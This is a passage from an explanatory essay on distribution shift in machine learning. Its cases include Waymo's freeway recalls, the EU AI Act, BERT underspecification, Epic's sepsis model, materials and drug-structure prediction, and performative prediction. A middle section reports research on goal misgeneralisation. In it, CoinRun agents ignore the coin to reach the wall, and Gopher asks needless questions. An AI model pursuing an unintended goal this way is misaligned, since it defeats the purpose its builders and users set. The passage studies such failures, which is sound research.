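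The cars were where they were allowed to be, and the designers had planned for a dark traffic light but not for so many at the same time. Waymo says its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts. Part of its remedy was to add information about regional power cuts to the cars' input, which a single dark light does not reveal. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, a problem that is difficult to solve if engineers treat each car as independent.

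Later events involved situations that the cars handled badly even when they occurred one at a time. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars were involved in 13 incidents at freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Curry (2026), *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Waymo halted freeway rides and issued a recall, then began to resume the rides in late July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

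On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Potter reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in every market. The DMV had barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways starting 11 November. A spokesperson told KQED that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective measures (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

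Waymo then announced two recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

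Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The company also claims 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles. This figure and the DMV's complaint can both be right, just as Program A can have a low error rate even if it misreads every refund.

A map boundary drawn in advance cannot exclude a lane that a road crew closes overnight. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new rules that partly address this problem. Local emergency officials can declare temporary zones that automated vehicles must leave and may not enter, and violations may lead to a permit being restricted or suspended. The boundary can therefore change in response to events, provided that an official learns of the danger and draws the zone before a car arrives.

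### Limits set by law

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on the weakest kind of bound. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider has in mind, including the context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both, so the deployment set they must consider in effect includes inputs that users are likely to supply against instructions.

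Organisations that use high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions. As far as they control the input data, they must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. This second duty covers the mix of inputs, which a gate cannot enforce. A legal duty does not block an unsuitable input when someone supplies it, but it gives a bank or an employer a reason to stay within the plan, and gives the authorities grounds to act if they discover a breach.

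An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. High-risk systems embedded in products, including medical devices and machinery, have until 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The invoice program is in neither group, so its builder would have to write and enforce her own rule.

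### The pressure to widen use

A bound that holds on the first day may not last, because people have reasons to use a system for more when it works well. The purchasing department would like the invoice program to read suppliers' invoices too, and the builder only has to delete a line from the gate. Everyone can see the hours this would save, but the errors will stay hidden until somebody checks. Months without a mistake also make people confident, even though the gate kept out every supplier's invoice during that time, so those months provide no evidence about how the program would handle them.

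Waymo's permitted area has grown in this way, with official approval at each step. The California Public Utilities Commission recounts the history in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). In December 2022 the area covered San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County. The DMV added parts of the Los Angeles area in January 2024, San José and more of the Peninsula in March 2025, and further parts of Northern and Southern California, along with a new type of vehicle, in November 2025.

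When Waymo asked the commission to approve passenger service in the newest areas, 29 organisations and individuals wrote in support, including associations for blind people, chambers of commerce and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. They expected fewer collisions and better transport for people who cannot drive. These are good reasons, and they make an extension hard to refuse.

San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the San Francisco power cut. The commission's staff answered that they could consider only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the existing requirements, and that road safety was the DMV's responsibility. They approved the extension in August 2026. California thus requires approval for extending a service as well as for driving, but the agency's objection about the power cut was outside the scope of this review.

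Use can also grow while the permitted area stays the same. As Waymo's fleet and ridership grew, a confirmation procedure designed for its early deployment had to serve many more cars. It didn't take a new kind of input for this to go wrong. An extended invoice program would face the same risk if all its refused inputs went to one clerk who could handle five a day and then received five hundred.

The builder can widen the program's use more carefully by keeping the refused inputs, asking the user for the right outputs, and testing the program on these new examples before she changes the gate that refused them. Some extensions would still defeat her original purpose in choosing examples, which was to avoid having the program interpret human language. For instance, it would have to interpret human language to act on notes that customers write in the margin.

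### Tasks that allow a guarantee

A guarantee is best suited to tasks whose inputs a machine can check completely and whose correct outputs depend only on the recorded input. Converting dates from one format to another is a good example. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so a computer can run every candidate program on all of them, and the user can settle any disagreements between the programs. Translating a fixed set of product codes for a new database is similar. In both tasks, a wrong output does not change which input comes next, unlike a wrong turn by an aircraft.

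If a system affects its later inputs, the builder also needs an accurate model of how its surroundings respond. Bak and Tran could prove something about two aircraft because a few equations describe how the aircraft move, and even then they had to assume that the intruder never turns. No comparable equations describe road crews, police officers and pedestrians. For driving, as for hiring or medical diagnosis, a builder can offer at most a measured error rate for a particular mix of cases and a commitment to keep measuring as the mix changes.

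Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a transit-design system that its engineers could easily restrict to a single input, the data for one city. It would still be hard to guarantee that the output is right. The engineers built the system because they do not have the right design for that city, so they have nothing to compare its output with.

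## What goes wrong when deployment drifts from the examples?

An error rate holds only for the mix of inputs used to measure it. Distribution shift is any difference between the source of the examples and the source of the deployment inputs. As Corfield pointed out, some shift is unavoidable if time counts as an input. An input gate also doesn't stop the mix of admitted inputs from changing. Many shifts are harmless, but a shift does damage if inputs that the installed program handles differently from the intended rule become common, or if the intended rule itself changes.

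### How examples and deployment can differ

*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) explains that two data sources can differ in their inputs, in the rule that gives the right outputs, or in both. Under covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes. For example, refunds might rise from one invoice in two hundred to one in five, while the right output for each refund stays the same. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, uses the term "posterior drift" for a change in the rule. If the accounts department stops wanting leading zeros, the right output for "INV-2026-0173" changes from "0173" to "173", even though the invoices look the same.

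A shift can also break a link between a feature and the right answer. Suppose every invoice that the clerk marked as needing a second signature has a total above £1,000 and the initials of a manager who had already looked at it. "Yes if the total is above £1,000" and "yes if there are initials" both fit all the examples. In deployment, the program receives invoices before any manager does, so the rule about initials gives "no" every time. Strictly speaking, this is a change in the mix of inputs, since large invoices without initials were absent before and are now common. Grue-like rules make this change dangerous because the two rules that fit the examples give different answers for those invoices.

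*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a real case, a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, but nobody would have marked a new patient's skin yet.

D'Amour and colleagues separate two reasons why a model might learn such a rule. The first is that the doctors may have used information that the photograph does not contain. The most accurate predictor on the training data would then have to use the ink, and every retraining would give the same defect. The second reason applies to the invoices, where the total alone is enough to get every example right, so the learning method could equally well return the good rule or the bad one. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can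 return many predictors that do about equally well on fresh data from the training source. These predictors are the machine-learning counterpart of surviving programs.

### A limit on errors after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how badly a rule can do after a shift. Let ε_S(h) be the error rate of an installed program h on the source of the examples, and ε_T(h) its error rate in deployment. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, their result is:

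ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ + λ

The distance Δ depends on the builder's list of candidate programs. Any two candidates disagree at some rate on the source of the examples and at some rate in deployment, and Δ is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the source and in deployment that any single candidate achieves.

The proof is short. Let h* be that best single rule.

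1. In deployment, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong. So ε_T(h) is at most the rate at which h and h* disagree there, plus ε_T(h*).
2. By the definition of Δ, they disagree in deployment at most Δ more often than they do on the source of the examples.
3. On the source of the examples, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).
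4. Adding these together gives ε_S(h) + Δ + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms make up λ.

Ben-David and colleagues state the theorem for yes-or-no rules, but these steps work for any outputs. The table applies them to the invoice program, with A, B and C as the candidates except where stated. It assumes the company issues four thousand invoices a year, numbered from 0001.

| Situation | ε_S(h) | Δ | λ | Limit | Actual error |
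|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A installed, user means C, refunds rise to one in five | 0.5% | 19.5% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Program C installed, no refunds, user stops wanting leading zeros | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Program C installed, user means C, examples from 2024 and deployment in 2025, reversing program also a candidate | 0% | 99% | 0% | 99% | 0% |

The builder can estimate ε_S(h) by testing in the usual way. She can estimate Δ without knowing any correct outputs, by running the candidates on old and new invoices and counting disagreements. Ben-David and colleagues show that samples without answers are enough whenever the class of rules has a finite VC dimension. For a class too large to list, they suggest training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it succeeds easily, the sources are far apart.

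The builder cannot measure λ from her examples, because it includes an error rate in deployment, which she can't calculate without the right outputs there. In the second row, the invoices are the same whether or not the user still wants leading zeros. No calculation from her examples and the new invoices can therefore distinguish the two cases, even though λ is 0 in one and 25 percent in the other. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls this term "nonestimable" and adds that even reducing the distance between the inputs to zero might not be enough.

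The grue problem returns in the third row. The reversing program agrees with C on every 2024 invoice and disagrees with it on about 99 percent of those from 2025. With both programs on the list, Δ is so large that the limit is useless, even though C makes no errors. The builder can measure Δ, and she can bring it down to zero by removing the reversing program from the list. But the limit is then low only if λ, which she can't measure, is also low, and λ is low only if the user does not want the digits reversed.

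She can still use the theorem to work out which kinds of new data would help. It only sets an upper limit on error, so a system may do much better than that limit. Experiments are needed to find out how systems actually behave after a shift.

### Equal scores, different rules

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the same pretrained language model, BERT, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

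All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the usual test, which was drawn from the same source as the training data. They also mostly gave the same answers. Of the 9,815 test items, every model was right on 6,526 and every model was wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then used a second test, HANS, built to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made only from its words. This usually works on the training data, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

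A builder who looked only at the usual test would have had no reason to prefer one of these models to another. Chance had settled the choice between them, not the training data. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), which studied the same 100 models, the relatively successful ones used syntactic features, while the others treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words.

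The models' performance was reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS. The large differences were in the category where the words overlap but the conclusion does not follow, just as Programs A and C differ only on refunds. Guessing would score 50 percent, so even the best model was only modestly better than chance on the swaps. It would be generous to say that some runs found the intended rule and others missed it, since perhaps none of the 100 found it.

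D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in several other fields. Their simplest case is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 give growth of 0.2 a day. In the model, infections peak at about 30 percent of the population in the first case and about 4.5 percent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues plot two fits to the same early data whose peaks are orders of magnitude apart. The fitting procedure returns one or the other depending on its starting value of D.

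They also retrained a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, producing ten versions that differed only in their random starting weights. Accuracy varied more between versions on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two versions assigned similar probabilities of disease to images from the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones to images from the new camera. In genetics, they built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye that did about equally well on British patients. A predictor's performance on those patients correlated only weakly with its performance on others (rank correlation 0.135).

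An average can hide this problem. If all ten eye models had lost the same amount of accuracy on the new camera, a hospital could have measured the loss once and allowed for it. But the losses differed, so a test of one version is weak evidence about the next, even if the developer changes only the random seed.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

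*CoinRun* (2023) points out that "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every training level. The second is therefore a grue-like alternative to the first. In one of the paper's test levels, the agent is stuck jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in plain view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the system keeps its skills after a shift but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in its training favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the learning method.

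An agent can also bring about the shift itself. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a game in which an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, which put it in a situation it had rarely met in training. It then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, when it could have been collecting apples.

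### Ten examples and a needless question

Another case from the same paper is closer to specifying a task by example. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions with exactly two unknowns, such as "j + o − 6". In each dialogue, the model asks for the value of each unknown and then gives the answer.

Gopher was then given expressions with zero to three unknowns. It handled those with one or three correctly, but asked needless questions when there were none. Given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied "6". Its behaviour fitted the rule "ask at least one question, then answer", which agrees with the intended rule on every expression that has an unknown.

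The examples contained no expressions with one, three or no unknowns, but only those with none caused trouble. So whether an input is new is a poor guide to whether the system will get it wrong. That depends on whether the rules that fit the examples disagree about the input, which no one can tell by counting unknowns unless they already have the rival rule in mind. A gate that admitted only expressions with at least one unknown would have made Gopher's rule harmless.

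The prompt also included an English instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Gopher made its mistake despite this instruction, so the mistake was not caused by specifying the task with examples alone.

All these experiments are old. BERT dates from 2018 and Gopher from 2021, and a current language model would very probably answer "8". But the general mechanism does not depend on the model's age. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both under every training condition. It proves that a large class of training methods may then produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal under new conditions, but it does not show how often this happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation.

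SYNTRA, a newer system, made the same kind of mistake in 2025 when it failed to cut the string at the first capital letter. More capable models are better at selecting among rules for ordinary tasks, so they probably make fewer such mistakes, but they still have to select one whenever several rules fit the examples.

### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Hospitals provide a good test of a narrow system in the field. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model did only this task and took its inputs from a structured record. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

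Researchers usually grade such models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 across 922,754 patients elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

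A change in the mix of patients explains part of this. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Another likely cause, similar to the manager's initials, is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection.

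Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital could adjust using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
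| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four sites, and its AUROC was close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found. This counts in favour of narrow systems, because a developer who found out what had gone wrong was able to fix much of it. But the same score meant different things at different sites. Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60 percent of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

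All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so Wong and colleagues could not tell how it would have performed unadjusted. Their figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable then. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. Restricting the inputs improved the model's results, but someone still had to diagnose the patients left out.

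### Mild shifts and better models

The first Epic model is an unusually bad case. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed studies of models that predict when patients in intensive care will get worse. In the studies that tested a model at a new hospital, AUROC fell by a modest 0.037 on average, and in about one case in twenty it rose by more than 0.05.

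The losses varied widely around the average. About half the models lost more than 0.05, and the worst lost 0.391, enough to make an excellent model no better than guessing. Only 84 of the 572 studies had tested their model at another hospital, and most of those used one or both of the same two American datasets. A hospital that buys a model without testing it can reasonably hope for a small loss, but it can't know whether its model is one of the bad ones.

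Larger models with broader pretraining also tend to perform better when deployment drifts from the examples. D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with a larger one, BiT, which its developers had first trained on a separate collection of about 300 million images. The percentages below are average accuracies over many retrainings.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
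| Usual test images | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Heavily pixelated images | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Everyday objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 52.0% |

BiT scored about ten percentage points higher than ResNet-50 on the usual test and more than twice that on each of the others. Two retrained copies of BiT disagreed on 25 percent of the images of objects in unusual settings, compared with 51 percent for ResNet-50. So the larger model's surviving rules were better and varied less. But 25 percent is still a lot of disagreement between copies that differ only in how their last stage of training began. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that, as models grow, the choices left open by the data may account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

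### Wider training and its limits

The other remedy is to choose better examples. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. Shah and colleagues solved the problem in the game with monsters by training on 100-step episodes, long enough for the agent to meet situations with no monsters left.

The amount of variety needed is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a larger and larger region around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, long after the corner had stopped being a perfect guide.

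In these cases the researchers already knew which rival rule they wanted to eliminate. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reduces the need for this knowledge by selecting training situations automatically. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. An agent that runs past the coin to the wall has high regret on any level where the two are apart, so a method that selects for high regret will train it on more of those levels. The method helps if the level generator can produce such levels and the reward is correct on all of them. A person who specifies a task by example has no such reward and must supply the right output each time.

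Some new inputs are much less familiar than others. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network learning to recognise forks. If it has seen forks with three and five tines, one with four is new but lies between familiar cases. A fork with six tines falls outside them in one respect, and a wooden one with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, falls outside them in several. Adding examples at the edges of the training set turns some distant cases into near ones. Varying irrelevant features, such as lighting and background, also helps, because then none of them reliably accompanies the right answer. If the clerk's examples had included some large invoices without initials, they would have ruled out the rule about initials.

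In an open setting, however, no training set can cover everything. There are too many combinations, and new situations keep arising after training. The data for a sepsis model released in 2018 could not have included a patient with COVID-19. A better learner cannot always fill the gap, because the old examples may be consistent with opposite answers to a new case. Suppose the company starts issuing invoices in euros. An invoice for €1,050 has a number above 1,000 but is worth less than £1,000, so twenty examples in pounds do not determine whether it needs a second signature.

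A domain-restricted system is less exposed to drift, because its inputs vary in fewer ways and a gate can sometimes limit them to a set small enough to check in full. But covering every input does not protect the builder if the correct outputs later change, as in the case of leading zeros.

To detect such a change, she has to keep asking for right outputs after deployment. She can then measure the error in the new conditions, including the part of λ that she could not measure from her original examples. The rule of three applies to each month's invoices separately, so she needs a fresh random sample every month. Wong and colleagues likewise advise each hospital to test the sepsis model on its own patients. If she finds mistakes in a monthly sample, she can still keep her old examples. Ben-David and colleagues show how to weight a large set of old examples against a small set of new ones.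 In their experiments on classifying opinions, a suitable weighting did better than using either set alone or treating the two equally.

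## What if the system is wanted for its answers to new inputs?

To test a program after its inputs shift, the builder needs someone who can supply the right outputs for the new inputs. A clerk can do this for invoices, because he could do the work himself and the program only saves him time. Scientists and engineers more often want a system for cases that nobody has solved. A chemist gains little from predictions about compounds she has already measured. Confining such a system to inputs like its examples may remove the reason for having it.

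How much she loses depends on how far the useful cases lie from the examples, and people are not very good at judging this.

### How new are new materials?

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, trained models to predict a compound's formation energy, which is the energy it absorbs or releases when it forms from its elements. In one set of tests, they removed every compound containing a certain element from the training data, then tested the model on those compounds. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On one large database, their best neural network scored above 0.95 for 85 percent of the elements, and a simpler method built from decision trees did so for 68 percent.

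Across more than 700 tests of this kind, most models did well on most tasks. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the models' internal representations of each compound and measured how densely the training data surround each test case. Most of the supposedly new compounds had close neighbours in the training data.

| Left out of the training data | Share of test cases within the range of the training data |
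|---|---|
| Elements in the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Structures with five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

This favours the bounded deployment reply. A chemist who keeps her system within the range of its examples can still ask it about many compounds that nobody has made, including some that contain an element absent from the examples.

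The results were poor for the 87 percent of oxygen compounds that lay outside the range of the training data, with R² close to 0. More data did not reliably help. When Li and colleagues increased the training set for the hydrogen test from ten thousand structures to a million, the average error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold, because the model fit more and more closely a pattern that hydrogen does not follow. The predictions for oxygen compounds still had some value because the network overestimated their energies fairly consistently. It therefore ranked them well (a correlation of 0.9), and a chemist with a few measurements could correct much of the bias.

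Whether a compound counts as new also depends on the vocabulary. Most of the models describe an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so an unfamiliar element resembles familiar ones. A language model in the study was given only each element's name, and it did worst on most of the tests that left out an element. Li and colleagues point out that a model that gives each element its own arbitrary label cannot, in principle, generalise to a new one. This difficulty is similar to Goodman's. Chemists chose the useful vocabulary over a century or more of work, and a builder who adopts it also adopts a preference among rules that her examples could not have given her.

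### Fitting drugs to proteins

Results from drug research are less encouraging. Several AI systems now predict the combined shape of a protein and a small molecule, called a ligand, that sits in a pocket on it. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four of these systems, including AlphaFold3, on 2,600 structures published after the systems' training data ended. They scored each structure by its similarity to the closest training case, counting both the shape of the pocket and the position of the ligand in it. All four systems became less accurate as similarity fell.

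To check whether the unfamiliar cases were simply harder, Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional physics-based program the correct shape of each protein and used it to place the ligand. It did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar cases, so the physics of the unfamiliar cases was no harder. They also copied the ligand's position from the most similar known structure. On the most familiar cases, this crude method came quite close to AlphaFold3's performance, at least when they judged only the ligand's position.

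A date cut-off had hidden much of the problem. Three quarters of the ligands in the new structures scored above 50 out of 100 for similarity to something in the training data, as did 87 percent of the cases in an older benchmark that developers commonly use. Anyone who assumed that structures published later were unlike the training data would have overestimated these systems. There is also less evidence about the least familiar structures, which matter most for new drugs. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a public subset of the benchmark, has 76 structures in its least familiar band, compared with 477 in its most familiar.

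A later system, Boltz-2, had over 25,000 more training structures than its predecessor. These made more of the test cases familiar but did not visibly improve its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The systems could also be wrong on familiar cases. In one, all four gave part of a ligand the wrong handedness even though the input stated the right one, perhaps because they were copying a similar group in the closest training structure. Even so, *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* reports that the systems generally beat conventional docking programs, though they still have trouble with new binding positions.

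### Searching for the best design

Researchers chose the inputs in these tests, but a system that searches for good designs chooses its own, and its choices tend to be bad for the builder.

Suppose a protein engineer has a thousand candidate proteins, all with a true brightness of 1.0, and a learned rule whose errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. If she picks the candidate with the highest prediction, that prediction will probably be about 1.3, but the protein's brightness will be 1.0. The gap arises because she selected the protein whose brightness the rule overestimated most, even though the rule is no less accurate than she thought.

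A grue-like rule can do more damage when the system is used to search for the best input. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses a set of 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all of which other researchers had measured for brightness. A rule could be right about every variant except a dull one that it rates as by far the brightest. Its error rate would be about 0.01 percent, and it would pass a test on 300 randomly chosen variants about 96 percent of the time. But a search that uses the rule to find the brightest variant would always choose the dull one. The error-rate form of the reply assumes that inputs are selected independently of the rule's mistakes, which is false here because the search favors variants that the rule overrates.

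Restricting the whole system to one input does not prevent this. The transit-design system receives data for one city, but if it scores millions of possible networks with a learned rule, that rule has millions of inputs, and no person chose any of them.

Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift. The training data determine the rule, and the rule determines which inputs come next, while the true answer for each input stays the same. The engineer has to explore far enough from her examples to find something better, yet stay close enough to trust the predictions. In their experiments, a setting λ controls this balance. The chance of choosing a sequence is proportional to e^(λ × predicted brightness), so at λ = 0 every sequence is equally likely, and at λ = 6 a sequence whose predicted brightness is half a unit higher than another's is about twenty times as likely to be chosen.

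They also show how to give each prediction a range that contains the true brightness at least 90 percent of the time, or whatever share the engineer chooses. Their procedure first weights each protein by how much more likely the search was to pick it than the original sampling was. Then, for every possible brightness, it tests whether the designed protein would look out of place among the training data if it had that brightness, and it keeps the values for which the protein would not. The guarantee holds for any learning method.

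This improves on a plain error rate because the examples and the designs no longer have to come from the same distribution. The engineer must know how she picked both, but she often does. The original sampling must also have had some chance of producing every sequence the search might propose. Fannjiang and colleagues satisfied this condition by drawing their training proteins at random from all 8,192. The guarantee doesn't cover a search that tries an amino acid found in none of the sequences the engineer could have sampled. The ranges also tend to widen as the search moves away from the training data, until they are barely informative. The 90 percent describes only the procedure, as the 95 percent did for the invoice program.

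### Outputs that change later inputs

A protein's brightness does not depend on what anyone predicted, but people respond to predictions, or to what others do because of them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose, in a simple model from their paper, that a group of applicants defaults with probability 0.70 if the bank estimates their risk at 0.50, and that every point the bank adds to its estimate above 0.50 raises the true probability by a fifth of a point. The bank looks at the data and predicts 0.70. It acts on this, and the default rate rises to 0.74. It retrains and predicts 0.74, and the rate rises to 0.748. The process settles at 0.75, where the predicted rate equals the rate that results from acting on it.

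Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point performatively stable. They prove that retraining reaches one if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex and the world does not react too sharply to changes in the model. They also prove that retraining can fail to settle if any of these conditions is missing. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of methods that keep learning from new data. But a stable prediction need not be a good one. In the example, the bank would get the lowest average squared error by predicting about 0.83, which overstates the risk. That prediction pushes more people into default, and defaults are easier to predict when they are more likely than not. Few people would want a bank to reduce its error this way.

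Builders who keep to a narrow scientific domain avoid most of these effects. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), the effects arise whenever a prediction concerns people, and a crystal does not react to a forecast of its formation energy. Predictions about a transit system do concern people, even if the AI that designs it has no model of a human mind. Perdomo and colleagues mention that traffic predictions influence traffic.

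This is a problem for the reply because the deployment set now depends on the program. If D(h) is the set of inputs that turn up when program h is running, the builder needs h(x) = f(x) for every x in D(h), but she cannot list D(h) before she has chosen h.

The same thing happens without any people when a program acts repeatedly, as the aircraft system does. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, discuss programs that learn to act by copying an expert, for instance to steer a car. Suppose such a program errs with probability ε on the situations the expert meets. Earlier work by Ross and Bagnell showed that it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, rather than the roughly Tε one might expect, because one mistake may lead to a situation the expert never met, where the program has no examples to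 follow.

In the simplest bad case, the program gets every step wrong after its first mistake, so it is wrong at step t with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^t. With an error rate ε of 1 percent, it makes about 37 mistakes on average over 100 steps, compared with the one expected from a test on the expert's own situations. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no learning method can avoid the squared growth without further assumptions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can even grow exponentially with the number of steps if actions vary continuously, as the angle of a steering wheel does.

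The exact form of the reply does better here than the error-rate form. If a program matches the expert in every situation the expert could reach, its first action is the expert's, so its second situation is one the expert could have reached, and so on. The program therefore never leaves the set of situations in which it is right. The error-rate form allows a first mistake, after which errors can compound.

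Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger. The program acts, and an expert records what she would have done in each situation it reaches. The builder adds these answers to the old examples, retrains the program, and repeats the process. The examples then come from situations the program itself brings about, which partly restores the fair-sample assumption. Ross and colleagues used DAgger to train programs that drive in a racing game and play Super Mario Bros. DAgger suits a builder who wants to specify by examples, because the expert supplies only more outputs.

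The number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T, provided that an expert who took over after a mistake could soon recover, as a driver who has drifted towards the kerb can by steering back. DAgger helps less when the first mistake is irreversible. It also requires the builder to let an unreliable program act, preferably in a simulator, while she collects the data.

### When nobody has settled the answer

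In the cases so far, the right output existed whether or not anyone knew it. An oxygen compound has a formation energy before a chemist measures it, even if the examples didn't reveal it. But for some new inputs no right output exists, because the intended rule doesn't cover them.

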